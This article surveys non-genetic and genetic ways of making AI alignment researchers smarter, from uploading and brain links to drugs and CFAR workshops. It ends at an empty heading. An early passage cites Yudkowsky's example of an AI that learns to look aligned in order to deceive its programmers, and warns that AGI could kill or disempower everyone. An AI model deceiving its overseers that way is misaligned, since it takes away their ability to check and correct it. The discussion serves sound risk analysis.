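# Uploading, Brain Interfaces, Stimulation, Drugs and Training: Non-Genetic Routes to Smarter AI Alignment Researchers

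## Why did AI-risk pessimists want smarter alignment researchers?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want, even when the system is more capable than they are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, took up the problem around 2003, and universities and AI companies followed. After 2022, several writers at or close to MIRI, called the pessimists here, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill or disempower everyone if anyone built it with present knowledge. By AGI they mean a system that can out-think humanity and improve itself. They also doubted that people at their current level of intelligence could find the missing knowledge in time. Some of them concluded that the first job was to make smarter people. This is called human intelligence amplification (HIA), which covers any method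 that makes people better at solving hard problems. Proposed methods include drugs, brain stimulation, brain implants, training in reasoning, altering the genes of embryos, and running a copy of a researcher's brain on a computer.

The first view rests on the claim that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. Scientists usually learn by failing and trying again, but he argued that a serious failure with a system capable of killing everyone would leave no one to try again. Tests on weaker systems help only in part, because some problems appear only in stronger ones. His example is an AI that has learned to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers. He also argued that time is limited, because chips and algorithms spread. He guessed that two years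 after the leading developer gains the power to destroy the world, five others will have it too.

He would have settled for an AGI that carried out one enormous useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expected ordinary human science to solve the alignment problem if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky thought that more money and more people would do little to solve alignment. The field of AI safety could not recognise real progress if it happened, he wrote, so a billion dollars would mostly produce noise. He expected hiring proven geniuses from other fields at $5 million each to fail too, because their reputations came from fields where results come quickly and everyone can see who was right. In alignment, neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. He later said on Twitter that he no longer believed this civilisation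 would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, and that intelligence augmentation would have to come first.

If existing geniuses would flounder, it is not obvious why more intelligence would help. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares address this on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?* They blame misplaced confidence. Alchemists sincerely believed that they were close to making gold, and nothing in their own thinking warned them otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers are in the same position, so feeling sure of a solution is poor evidence of having one. Their counter-example is Einstein, who reached general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could have made it undeniable. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein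 or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice themselves rationalising, and might eventually stop expecting ideas to work that do not. They think alignment requires this trait because it allows only one attempt.

This argument is a conjecture, and Einstein is also evidence against it, since he spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. The argument holds only if people's judgement about their own ideas keeps improving as their ability rises beyond that of any human so far, and there is no data on this because no such people have existed.

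AI companies hope to have AI systems do the alignment research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve problems the best human researchers cannot would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They argue that enhanced people would at least start out "pre-aligned", with the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. These researchers would need to be smart enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, but not superintelligent themselves.

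### From a tweet to a reading list

In July 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked on Twitter for the best research agenda. Yudkowsky answered that it was human intelligence augmentation. He added that there was no time for genetically modified children to grow up, and listed four routes that might work on adults, including brain stimulation, neural interfaces and uploading. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a particular brain and running a model of it on a computer so that the model thinks and learns as that person would.

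The idea reappeared in MIRI's 2024 strategy update. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather pursue cognitive enhancement and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Uploading is the only method mentioned in the footnote. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope for technical work. A second footnote includes Soares's argument that regulators would struggle to judge when it had become safe to resume work on AGI, whereas emulation and enhancement carry lower risks and have clearer criteria for success.

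By the time of the book, the emphasis had moved to genes. Soares and Yudkowsky's page for biotechnologists, funders and policymakers, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, ends with a list of ten readings. Seven are about germline engineering, which means choosing or editing the genome from which a child develops. One is a general overview. Of the two about adults, one proposes editing genes in the brain, and the other, on brain-computer interfaces, is the only reading devoted to a non-genetic method. Uploading, drugs and stimulation have no entry of their own.

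One objection was that there was no time for children to grow up. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The book first calls for governments to shut down frontier AI development, and it presents enhancement as a use for the years or decades that a shutdown would provide. By this argument, enhanced researchers could not win a six-year race against the AI industry, and they would have even less chance of competing directly with superintelligence. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, by the same two writers, compares such a contest to entering cyborg horses, built with the technology of 1908, against the Model T.

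Embryo methods are an option if AI development is halted for a long time, but otherwise only methods that work on adults have any chance of producing smarter researchers in time. Most of the interest in non-genetic routes comes from this time limit.

Some readers rejected the premise that alignment needs smarter researchers. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update thought unenhanced people might solve technical alignment within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach, many of them starting from similar assumptions. A field can look hopeless until someone drops a mistaken assumption that its researchers share. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a wrong idea about absolute rest. The small number of original thinkers is a fair reason not to be certain that unenhanced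 people will fail, but it doesn't show that the problem is tractable. It also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint that the field could not recognise a solution if it had one.

### How much smarter?

Proposals for HIA usually state their gains in standard deviations (SDs), the unit of spread in a population. On IQ scales the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points. If scores follow the normal curve, each further SD is rarer than the last by a growing factor:

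| SDs above average | IQ | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion |

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and posts as tsvibt, sets the most explicit target in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He wants many people at 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean, a level he rounds to one in a trillion. On a normal curve, a world of eight billion should have about eight people at 6 SD or above and most likely nobody at 7. He wants people this capable because he thinks reaching AGI safely requires solving philosophical problems within some decades, and he judges those problems too hard for anyone now alive. He stops at 7 because every further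 change to the process that creates humans adds risk.

"7 SD" is best read as "clearly beyond the greatest living thinkers" rather than as an exact figure. No IQ test can distinguish 6 SD from 7, because there is nobody to calibrate it on, and Benson-Tilsen treats IQ as a very imperfect proxy for the ability to solve problems. Methods that could produce people at or beyond the level of the greatest living thinkers count as strong HIA, and methods that add a few points count as weak HIA. Even advocates use these terms loosely, and in later essays Benson-Tilsen applies "strong" to gains of 30 or 50 IQ points (2 or 3.3 SD).

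These writers measure every other method against germline engineering. It relies on a polygenic score, which adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its statistical association with IQ. The scores Benson-Tilsen cites explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is about one third (the square root of 0.12 is 0.35). Raising a genome's score by 10 SD would therefore give an expected IQ gain of about 3.3 SD, or 50 points. Laboratories might build such a genome by editing stem cells, by assembling chosen chromosomes, or by putting cells through repeated rounds of the division that makes eggs and sperm and keeping the best-scoring cells each time. The main obstacle is that a cell needs the right epigenetic marks, chemical marks on its DNA, to grow into a healthy child, and nobody yet knows how to set them reliably. The child would then have to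 grow up, and could not have consented to the procedure. Benson-Tilsen considers germline engineering the most politically contentious method, but still calls it the way that will work. By his own arithmetic, however, a child of average starting prospects would end up at 3.3 SD, less than half the target of 7 SD. Reaching the target with the same 10 SD increase would require a score that explains about half of the variation in IQ, unless the parents were already far above average.

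### Faster AGI, and ability without wisdom

In *HIA and X-risk part 2* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Benson-Tilsen made the case against his own programme, which is that smarter people might build AGI sooner. Extra intelligence helps most with work held back by a lack of difficult ideas, such as speculative research on new kinds of AI. That research needs little more than conversation and a home computer, so it is hard for regulators to detect. Research that makes AI more capable also divides well among many people, because there are always experiments to run and new ideas can be combined with others. Alignment research is more serial. Each newcomer has to learn why whole families of approaches fail before doing anything useful, so adding many fairly smart recruits helps little. Other work that might hold back AGI, such as persuading the public and negotiating laws, depends on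 patience and legwork and would gain least from extra intelligence. Money and status already draw able people towards AI companies.

Benson-Tilsen replies in a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, posted under the name tsvibt. One of its arguments is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not lower the risk, it would be an odd coincidence for today's level to be the safest one, so raising it probably helps. Benson-Tilsen does not claim that this is a proof, and someone who fears faster AI research can easily answer that less intelligent AI researchers would indeed be safer.

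His stronger argument is that new ideas should help careful developers more than reckless ones. A reckless developer can fail many times and learn from each failure, since an AGI that does not work kills nobody, whereas a careful one has to be right the first time, which takes theory and foresight. Benson-Tilsen adds that a world with plenty of human geniuses curing diseases would have less reason to gamble on AGI, and that smarter AI researchers would more easily see the danger in what they were building.

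The first essay argues that the lack of feedback in alignment makes brainpower more necessary, while the second argues that it makes brainpower less productive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen concedes that alignment benefits mainly from extremely smart people, while capabilities research can also use people who are merely smart. On that view, a modest gain across a whole population is the worst case.

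Who gets the enhancement matters just as much, and the advocates disagree about it. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a team of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly and working inside a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen thinks restricting access would be mostly infeasible and ethically fraught, and assumes that enhancement would be open to anyone. Enhanced people would then choose their own careers, and some would work for AI companies.

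The other weak point is that greater ability does not necessarily bring greater wisdom. Benson-Tilsen describes a three-year-old who wakes up with an adult's strength and a toddler's self-control. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on AI risk for many years, argued the point further in the comments under the essay. He estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, a figure he later cut to about six or seven million. He observed that almost none of them are doing anything about the risk from AI, even now that everybody has heard of it, and inferred that strategic good sense has surprisingly little to do with intelligence.

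Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, which better brains would perform better. Wei Dai's evidence also comes from people at around 3 SD, far below the target. But the reply is a prediction about people who do not exist, while Wei Dai's evidence is about real people. Benson-Tilsen told Wei Dai in the comments that he was still thinking the question through. He guessed that he would still place a high value on HIA, and also on finding ways to influence other traits, including good parenting.

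Yudkowsky once wrongly assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He and his co-founders started MIRI in 2000 on that assumption, aiming to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and he gave it up when he first looked into alignment. The case for enhanced researchers rests on a weaker assumption, that they would keep ordinary human motives, but the people now building AGI have those motives too.

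## Which ways of raising human intelligence had been catalogued?

Researchers were listing ways to raise human intelligence years before the pessimists took an interest. The best-known lists came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), by Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, covered methods ranging from education and mental training to drugs, magnetic stimulation, genetic modification, software, brain implants and better ways for groups to share knowledge. They separated conventional methods, such as schooling, from unconventional ones, such as drugs and implants, but expected the boundary to blur.

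As a rule of thumb, they wrote, biomedical methods improved performance on a typical test task by 10 to 20%. Memory techniques could improve it tenfold or more, but only on narrow tasks such as memorising strings of digits. Alignment research would need large gains across many tasks, which no method then in use offered. These percentages also measure performance on particular tasks, not IQ, so remembering 15% more words from a list does not make someone 15% more intelligent.

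Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how an intellect far beyond any human one might arise. One chapter compares artificial intelligence with four other paths:

- **Biological enhancement.** Bostrom thought this clearly feasible and able to produce at least weak forms of superintelligence, mainly through genetic selection. He found it implausible that a chemical could make a healthy person dramatically smarter.
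- **Whole brain emulation.** This would need very good scanning and computing but no theory of how intelligence works. He did not expect it within about fifteen years.
- **Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs).** These are devices that read signals from neurons, write signals to them, or both. He thought them an unlikely source of superintelligence, because a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a computer outside the body, without surgery.
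- **Networks and organisations.** Better ones might eventually make humanity as a whole weakly superintelligent, though he thought they would more probably help by speeding up other work.

*SRG 4*, a set of reading-group notes on these topics, lists brain interfaces that relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, allowed locked-in patients to communicate and moved robot arms. All of these uses restore an ability lost to illness or injury. The examples for organisations are older and more impressive, since they include writing and printing.

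Bostrom was asking how superintelligence might arise, not how to produce better researchers. A method could raise intelligence by 2 SD and still fall far short of superintelligence as he defined it, so his doubts about brain interfaces do not rule out a gain useful to alignment.

### A map of 46 methods

A less well-known survey covered methods an adult could try straight away. Joe Corabi, a philosopher, led the research from May to August 2011 and wrote the survey, with help from Justin Shovelain and Geoff Anders. Anders (2021) reported on the work in *Intelligence Amplification Map*.

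The group hoped to start a feedback loop in which people studying intelligence amplification would use their results to make themselves smarter and then do better research. They did not know how hard such a loop would be to start, or whether the people it made smarter would act for humanity's benefit.

Corabi sorted the methods by what a person does rather than by the mental ability each is supposed to improve, because psychologists disagree about which abilities are fundamental. His nine categories were direct cognitive training, cognitive heuristics, creativity training, meditation, biofeedback, nootropics (drugs or supplements taken to improve thinking), nutrition, exercise and physical brain stimulation. He had no category for genetic methods or emulation.

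He then rated 46 methods from 1 to 5 on the size of the effect, the importance of that kind of effect, the chance that the method works, and its cost, with a question mark where he could not judge. Only four methods seemed likely to have notable effects in important circumstances, and all four are ways of memorising things. Three use vivid mental images. In the method of loci, for example, a person imagines each item at a different point along a familiar route, then mentally retraces the route to recall them. The fourth, chunking, means splitting a long string into short groups, as people do with telephone numbers.

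This was an odd result, because Corabi had set out to concentrate on methods that improve underlying abilities, and he classed these four as heuristics, which help people use the abilities they already have. He also described a serious weakness of the image-based methods. A list memorised this way is much like a list on paper, and people still need a lot of rehearsal before they can draw inferences from it or connect it with anything else. Such methods are also of limited use to alignment researchers, who seldom have trouble remembering the relevant facts.

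Anders called the assessment shallow. The group had tested few of the methods itself and was not highly confident in the ratings. In places, Corabi's text is more hopeful than the conclusion. He called meditation one of the most promising indirect methods and saw some reason for optimism about intensive training. The group chose cognitive training as its next subject for closer study.

### Copying nature or working it out

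Benson-Tilsen's October 2024 overview starts from his much higher target of 7 SD. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes it in a reading list as the general overview. Yudkowsky and Soares remark there that much science bears on enhancing intelligence, but few people have discussed the technical challenge directly.

Benson-Tilsen describes two ways to learn what makes a brain smarter. One is to "copy nature's work". Billions of people differ in their genes and abilities, so researchers can look for the differences that go with high ability and reproduce them without knowing why they help. The other is to "figure it out ourselves" by testing changes, studying what a brain needs to function, or thinking about how to think.

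Germline engineering is his clearest case of copying. A polygenic score can pick out a promising genome even if nobody understands what most of its variants do. He also counts connections between brains as copying, because neurons have already evolved the ability to organise themselves usefully when they connect to other neurons. With an ordinary brain-computer interface, by contrast, a programmer would have to write software that turns a person's neural signals into something that helps that person think, and he argues that nobody knows how to do this.

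He places brain emulation among the methods that people must figure out for themselves, because a faithful copy is only as clever as the original, and making it cleverer requires someone to discover which changes would help. The classification doesn't fit perfectly, since running a copy faster, or running many copies at once, would get more work out of the same mind without any such discovery. He lists both among the advantages of emulation.

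The overview opens with a table that scores the methods, with a caption that reads in part, "I made up the made-up numbers in this table of made-up numbers". The scores are the author's intuitions, stated clearly enough for other people to dispute, and not measurements or forecasts from a model. One column scores value drift, meaning a change in what a person or emulation wants, caused by enhancing or copying them. Brain emulation scores highest. Its builders would have to fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever seemed to work, while the other methods begin with a living human who has a body and a childhood.

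His reasons are more useful than his scores. For each method that he takes seriously, the text of the overview gives a mechanism and the main obstacles:

| Method | How it would work | Source of the design | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Scan a brain, simulate it, then improve the software | Figure it out | Little knowledge of slow processes in neurons; partial success could speed up AGI |
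| Adult gene editing | Edit variants associated with higher IQ into an adult's brain cells | Copy nature | Delivery to the cells; damage to DNA; a ceiling of about 2 or 3 SD |
| Germline engineering | Grow a child from a cell with many such variants | Copy nature | Setting epigenetic marks correctly; the child has to grow up |
| Signalling molecules | Use the body's own chemical signals to switch on useful brain states, such as a child's capacity to learn | Copy nature | Unknown harms; some learning periods may be gone for good |
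| Links within one brain | Join distant brain areas through millions of electrodes | Copy nature | Implants make under 10,000 connections; a major effect probably needs over a million |
| Links between two brains | Join two people through thousands of electrodes | Copy nature | Unclear whether it would help much with philosophical problems |
| Links to tissue in a vat | Join a brain to neurons grown in a laboratory | Copy nature | Growing tissue that does useful work |
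| Neural transplantation | Put over 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain | Not stated | Risky surgery; the new neurons may not integrate |
| Support for thinking | Better tools, habits of thought and research groups | Figure it out | Thinking is hard to observe, so people cannot easily share or correct it |

Most of the methods in the 2011 survey appear only in a list of quick dismissals at the end. Benson-Tilsen calls nootropics, brain training, mnemonic systems, note-taking software and ordinary brain-computer interfaces "weaksauce". He is less sure about magnetic brain stimulation. He suggests it might free someone from inhibitions or an unhelpful mental state, but probably would not raise their upper limit, because people already reach their best thinking some of the time without it. He is slightly more hopeful about neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their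 own brain activity and learn to change it. He gives no evidence for these judgments, and they depend heavily on his target, since a pill that added 5 IQ points would be a remarkable medical discovery but would still count as weak here.

### Biology for people who are already grown

A 2025 overview on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, is narrower and limited to biological methods for adults and some teenagers. It leaves out brain interfaces, uploading, software and psychology, and covers gene editing only briefly because others had already written about it well. It still has the ambitious aim of reaching at least the level of existing geniuses.

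One catalogue sorts the possibilities by biological level, from genes and cells to whole-brain structure and energy supply. One candidate is the pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. Researchers who examined people's brain tissue found that differences in the size and branching of these cells' dendrites, the extensions that receive signals, accounted for about 25% of the variation in those people's IQ. Other candidates are the fatty insulation that adults continue to form around long nerve fibres as they learn, and the star-shaped cells that supply neurons with fuel.

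The general strategy is to look for master regulators, molecules that each control the activity of hundreds of genes, and use them to nudge an entire process such as dendrite growth. This resembles the idea of using signalling molecules, which Benson-Tilsen said he had not studied enough to judge. The 2025 overview is more hopeful, partly because of a belief that AI tools will make this kind of biology much faster.

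The evidence is mostly correlational, and correlations can mislead. Brain volume correlates with IQ at about 0.24 to 0.33 across the population, but much of that relationship disappears in comparisons between siblings, and in some studies all of it does. Larger dendrites might likewise be a result of whatever made someone intelligent in childhood, in which case growing them in a forty-year-old might do nothing. Pushing growth too hard could also cause seizures or tumours. The author concedes that nobody has a robust estimate of how many IQ points any of these methods would add. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether they belong with strong or weak amplification.

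### Algernon's law

Bostrom's scepticism about drugs rested partly on evolution. If a small chemical change could make healthy people much smarter, it is puzzling that human brains do not already make that change for themselves. Writers in this field call the argument Algernon's law. Yudkowsky took the name from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery makes a mouse and then a man highly intelligent, but the effect does not last. In the form that Benson-Tilsen gives it, the argument has these steps:

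1. Suppose that some change to the brain would make people more intelligent.
2. Suppose that evolution could have made the change, because the necessary mutations could have arisen and spread.
3. Other things being equal, more intelligent people left more descendants.
4. Evolution did not make the change.
5. The change therefore probably had some other effect that reduced the number of descendants by at least as much as the intelligence increased it.

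The conclusion is about how many descendants people leave, and a change can reduce that number without being bad for the person who has it. The argument also assumes that evolution had enough time. If human brains were still changing when farming and cities arrived, some useful changes may not have spread yet.

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg turned the same thought into a practical test, the "evolutionary optimality challenge". Anyone who proposes an enhancement should be able to explain why humans have not already evolved to have it. A good explanation is a reason to take the proposal seriously. If nobody can think of one, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback or does not work.

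They grouped the good explanations under three headings, and the six ways around the law in Benson-Tilsen's overview fit them fairly well. The simplest heading is changed trade-offs. Modern people have resources that evolution lacked, such as metal wires, radio, mechanical cooling and reliable food, and some old drawbacks now hardly matter.

Another way round is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while a person might gladly accept having fewer children in exchange for better thinking. Beyond some level, intelligence itself may also have reduced the number of children people had. Step 3 would then fail for the very gifted, and no further drawback would be needed to explain why a change that made people smarter had not evolved. Benson-Tilsen had already applied this reasoning to implants in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), suggesting that artificial connections could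 reassign parts of the brain according to what people value in their present environment.

The remaining explanation is that evolution could not produce the improvement. It works in small steps, each of which has to survive, so it cannot redesign a brain from scratch or run fibre-optic cable through one. It also selects weakly. Everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations, new ones appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only when the people who carry them have fewer surviving children. A laboratory could select far more strongly by choosing among a very large number of cells. The useful variants also already exist, and healthy, brilliant people carry many of them. Algernon's law is therefore a poor argument against germline engineering, at least up to the intelligence of people who have already lived.

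A brain that burns more energy is a good test case for the evolutionary challenge. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest, which is about 320 kilocalories a day for someone who uses 1,600 at rest. A brain that used 10% more would need another 32 kilocalories a day, roughly a third of a banana. In a famine thousands of years ago, a permanent extra demand might have killed some of the people who had it. In a rich country today, even a brain that used twice as much energy would need only one extra sandwich a day. The old disadvantage has almost gone, so the proposal has a reasonable answer to the challenge.

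That doesn't show that the extra energy would make anyone smarter. The brain's total energy supply hardly rises when a task becomes harder. The brain sends more energy to the circuits the task requires and less to others, so the limit may be how energy is distributed rather than how much food is available. Early imaging studies found that more intelligent people used less glucose on moderately difficult tasks. Genetic studies of intelligence mostly point to genes involved in the growth of neurons and their connections, with no particular concentration in genes for the cell's energy production. A brain that burned more energy might also have problems unrelated to food, such as excess heat or damage to cells. Abundant food removes one reason to expect the enhancement to fail, but researchers would still have to find a mechanism and test it.

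The law is most troublesome for the easiest methods. Evolution can readily adjust the level of a brain chemical, so anyone proposing a drug that does only that needs a good explanation of why evolution left the level where it was. Implants and emulation are easier to defend because evolution had no electrodes or computers, but engineers are furthest from being able to use these methods to raise intelligence.

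### Where the verdicts differ

None of these authors identified a drug, diet, brain game or stimulator that they expected to turn an able adult into a genius. Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen also agree that genetic methods are more promising than drugs, and that software on a computer connected to the brain would add little to what people can already do with a screen. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the authors relied mainly on published research and their own reasoning, and the 2011 ratings and 2024 scores were rough judgements.

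The catalogues differ most on tools for thinking. Bostrom and Sandberg thought that training and external tools could produce much larger gains than drugs, and Anders reported that memory techniques were the only promising methods out of 46. Benson-Tilsen briefly dismisses those techniques. Much of this difference comes from what each author was trying to improve. Someone who learns to memorise a thousand digits has improved enormously at that task but has not become visibly better at solving new philosophical problems.

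Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen disagree more substantively about connecting brains. Bostrom expected little from interfaces in general. Benson-Tilsen rejects interfaces with computers but thinks joining two people's brains is worth trying, since it might need roughly a hundredth as many connections as rewiring a single brain and will probably be feasible soon.

Both expect emulation to take a long time, but they differ over what makes it hard. Bostrom emphasised that it needs no theory of intelligence, only better versions of technologies that already existed in some form. Benson-Tilsen replies in effect that thinking depends on processes in neurons that last more than about five seconds, and that nobody understands these processes. If he is right, better scanners and faster computers would not be enough. He thinks some alternatives to germline engineering might arrive sooner, though he doubts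 that they would produce large gains.

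## Can training and thinking tools make better alignment researchers?

Some of the pessimists who came to hope for brain enhancement had first tried to teach people to think better. Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find a way around this. People around MIRI held a week-long "minicamp" and a longer boot camp that summer, which led to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit. Issa Rice and Vipul Naik trace its history in their *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

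The founders used "rationality" to mean forming accurate beliefs and acting on them effectively. They first imagined reaching hundreds of thousands of people through clubs and schools, but by 2012 they had settled on intensive workshops for small groups. A typical workshop was a four-and-a-half-day retreat for about 25 guests. Salamon counts about 1,900 people who have attended a programme at least that long.

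### Two techniques

Each class taught a technique, and the guests then tried it on problems from their own lives. One of the simplest was the trigger-action plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. The person first picks a small, specific goal, such as not giving up on a hard problem too early. They then choose a trigger that is easy to notice, such as reaching for the phone after getting stuck, and an action that takes a few seconds, such as writing one sentence about where the difficulty lies. They rehearse the pair in their imagination until the trigger brings the action to mind. Following the plan takes little willpower because the person has already decided what to do.

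A more ambitious technique, "internal double crux", was for people whose considered opinion and gut feeling disagreed. Salamon developed it partly from the way mathematicians read textbooks. A reader may accept that a proof is sound, notice that the theorem still does not seem obvious, and argue back and forth inwardly until it does. At workshops she ran a 90-minute version about AI risk:

1. The participant asks whether the risk is real, and whether words such as "AI" refer to anything definite.
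2. One side of the conversation gives the abstract arguments that the participant knows.
3. The other side gives what the participant actually expects to see happen.
4. The two sides answer each other until the participant reaches a view that both accept.

The aim was to combine two sources of knowledge, since either could contain something that the other had missed.

### The turn to AI safety

CFAR had presented itself as neutral about which causes its graduates should take up, but in December 2016 Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on the fairly small number of people working on threats to human survival, including AI researchers and graduate students. She argued that AI safety was shorter of good thinking, both by individuals and in groups, than of people who endorsed it. CFAR kept its general workshops, partly because it needed the income.

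Some readers objected. One, who doubted MIRI's work, had attended a workshop that May partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI. Another feared that participants would feel more pressure to accept the community's belief in AI risk than to think the question through, and suggested founding a second organisation for the new purpose.

CFAR had already been working with MIRI before the announcement. In July 2015 it ran the nearly three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. Its explanation of the grant, *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, reported only limited improvement at CFAR over the previous two years. The possible exception was the fellows programme, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI.

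In February 2018 the two organisations began a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. They held eight that year and many more in 2019. The classes covered reasoning techniques, forecasting and competing views of where the technical problems in alignment lie. Recruitment was again one of the purposes. A programme can bring able people into a field without improving their abilities, so MIRI's success in hiring is weak evidence that the training worked.

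### What CFAR measured

In a 2012 trial, CFAR randomly chose which applicants could attend. The trial found gains on brief questionnaires about emotional stability and general self-efficacy, which is a person's belief that they can solve the problems they meet. Dan Keys, CFAR's research associate, summarises the trial in a footnote to his *2015 Longitudinal Study* and warns that the sample was small and the trial measured many outcomes. Some gains could therefore be flukes, and any real ones probably looked larger than they were.

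The 2012 researchers also interviewed people about intellectual topics before the workshop and scored how well they reasoned, which was the measure closest to what alignment research needs. CFAR didn't repeat the interviews afterwards because the scores were unreliable and laborious to produce.

The later study was larger but had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find willing participants and then keep them away from workshops for a year. Keys surveyed 196 people shortly before workshops held between February 2014 and April 2015. About a year later, 135 of them (69%) answered again. He expressed each change in SDs of the pre-workshop scores. A gain of 0.3 SDs would move an average participant from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

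| Outcome | Change in SDs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | +0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | +0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | +0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | Yes |
| Score on one reasoning puzzle | +0.19 | No |
| General self-efficacy | +0.16 | Yes |
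| Income | +0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | No |

The reasoning puzzle was the only item in the table with a right answer. In it, Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she is not, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell. Of the participants who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% of those who saw it a year afterwards. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

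Keys also tested for three well-known biases, but the participants as a whole showed no significant sign of them even before the workshop. The study was too small to show whether CFAR had reduced them.

Without a control group, Keys had to try to rule out rival explanations in other ways. Normal maturation seemed unlikely to explain the improvement, because conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 SDs a year at that age, and participants who answered after fifteen months had not improved more than those who answered after six. To check whether the people who benefited least had ignored the second survey, he persuaded more people from the last two workshops to answer. This raised the response rate for those workshops to 88%, and their average improvement was the same as in the full sample. He had weaker evidence on whether people had signed up at an unusual point in their lives, because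 he relied on five CFAR staff, whose guesses pointed in both directions.

The study's most serious weakness is that it relies on self-report. A workshop that praises planning for obstacles also teaches participants which survey answers look good. Keys therefore puts less trust in the results on planning and helpful emotions, which were the two largest changes in the table. Income and hours worked, which enthusiasm is less likely to distort, did not change. The study gives some reason to think that participants felt better and worked with more motivation, but almost none to think that they became better at solving hard problems. Keys says that the accuracy of participants' beliefs was not a focus of the research.

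### Does training carry over to other tasks?

CFAR could not determine whether practice on one task improves performance on others, but other psychologists have studied this effect, which they call transfer. The best-known test case is dual n-back, a computer exercise in which squares light up on a grid while a voice reads out letters. The player must say whether the current square or letter matches the one from a set number of steps earlier, and that number rises as the player improves.

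Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that this practice raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. By 2011 critics had complained that her team timed the tests in an unorthodox way, as Corabi noted in the survey that Anders published. Later trials with better comparison groups were mostly disappointing. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 87 publications on working-memory training. They found that participants got better at the exercise and at tasks much like it, but that fluid intelligence did not convincingly improve when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

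Readers of *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* debated how to measure CFAR's results. One suggested Raven's Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Another replied that basically every attempt to raise fluid intelligence by training had failed, and that CFAR was not specifically trying to raise it.

Training against particular errors has a better record. Carey Morewedge and colleagues found in 2015 that a single session with an educational game or video reduced several biases, and that some of the improvement lasted at least two months. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge then tested students outside the laboratory, using a business case that the students did not know was a test of the training. Those who had already taken the session were less likely to choose a poor option that fitted their first hypothesis. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that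 less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy in forecasting tournaments by 6 to 11%.

These gains are real and require few resources. But all three studies used problems whose answers were known or soon would be, so researchers could discard lessons that did not work. Someone designing a course for alignment researchers has no such answers to test the lessons against.

### What went wrong at CFAR

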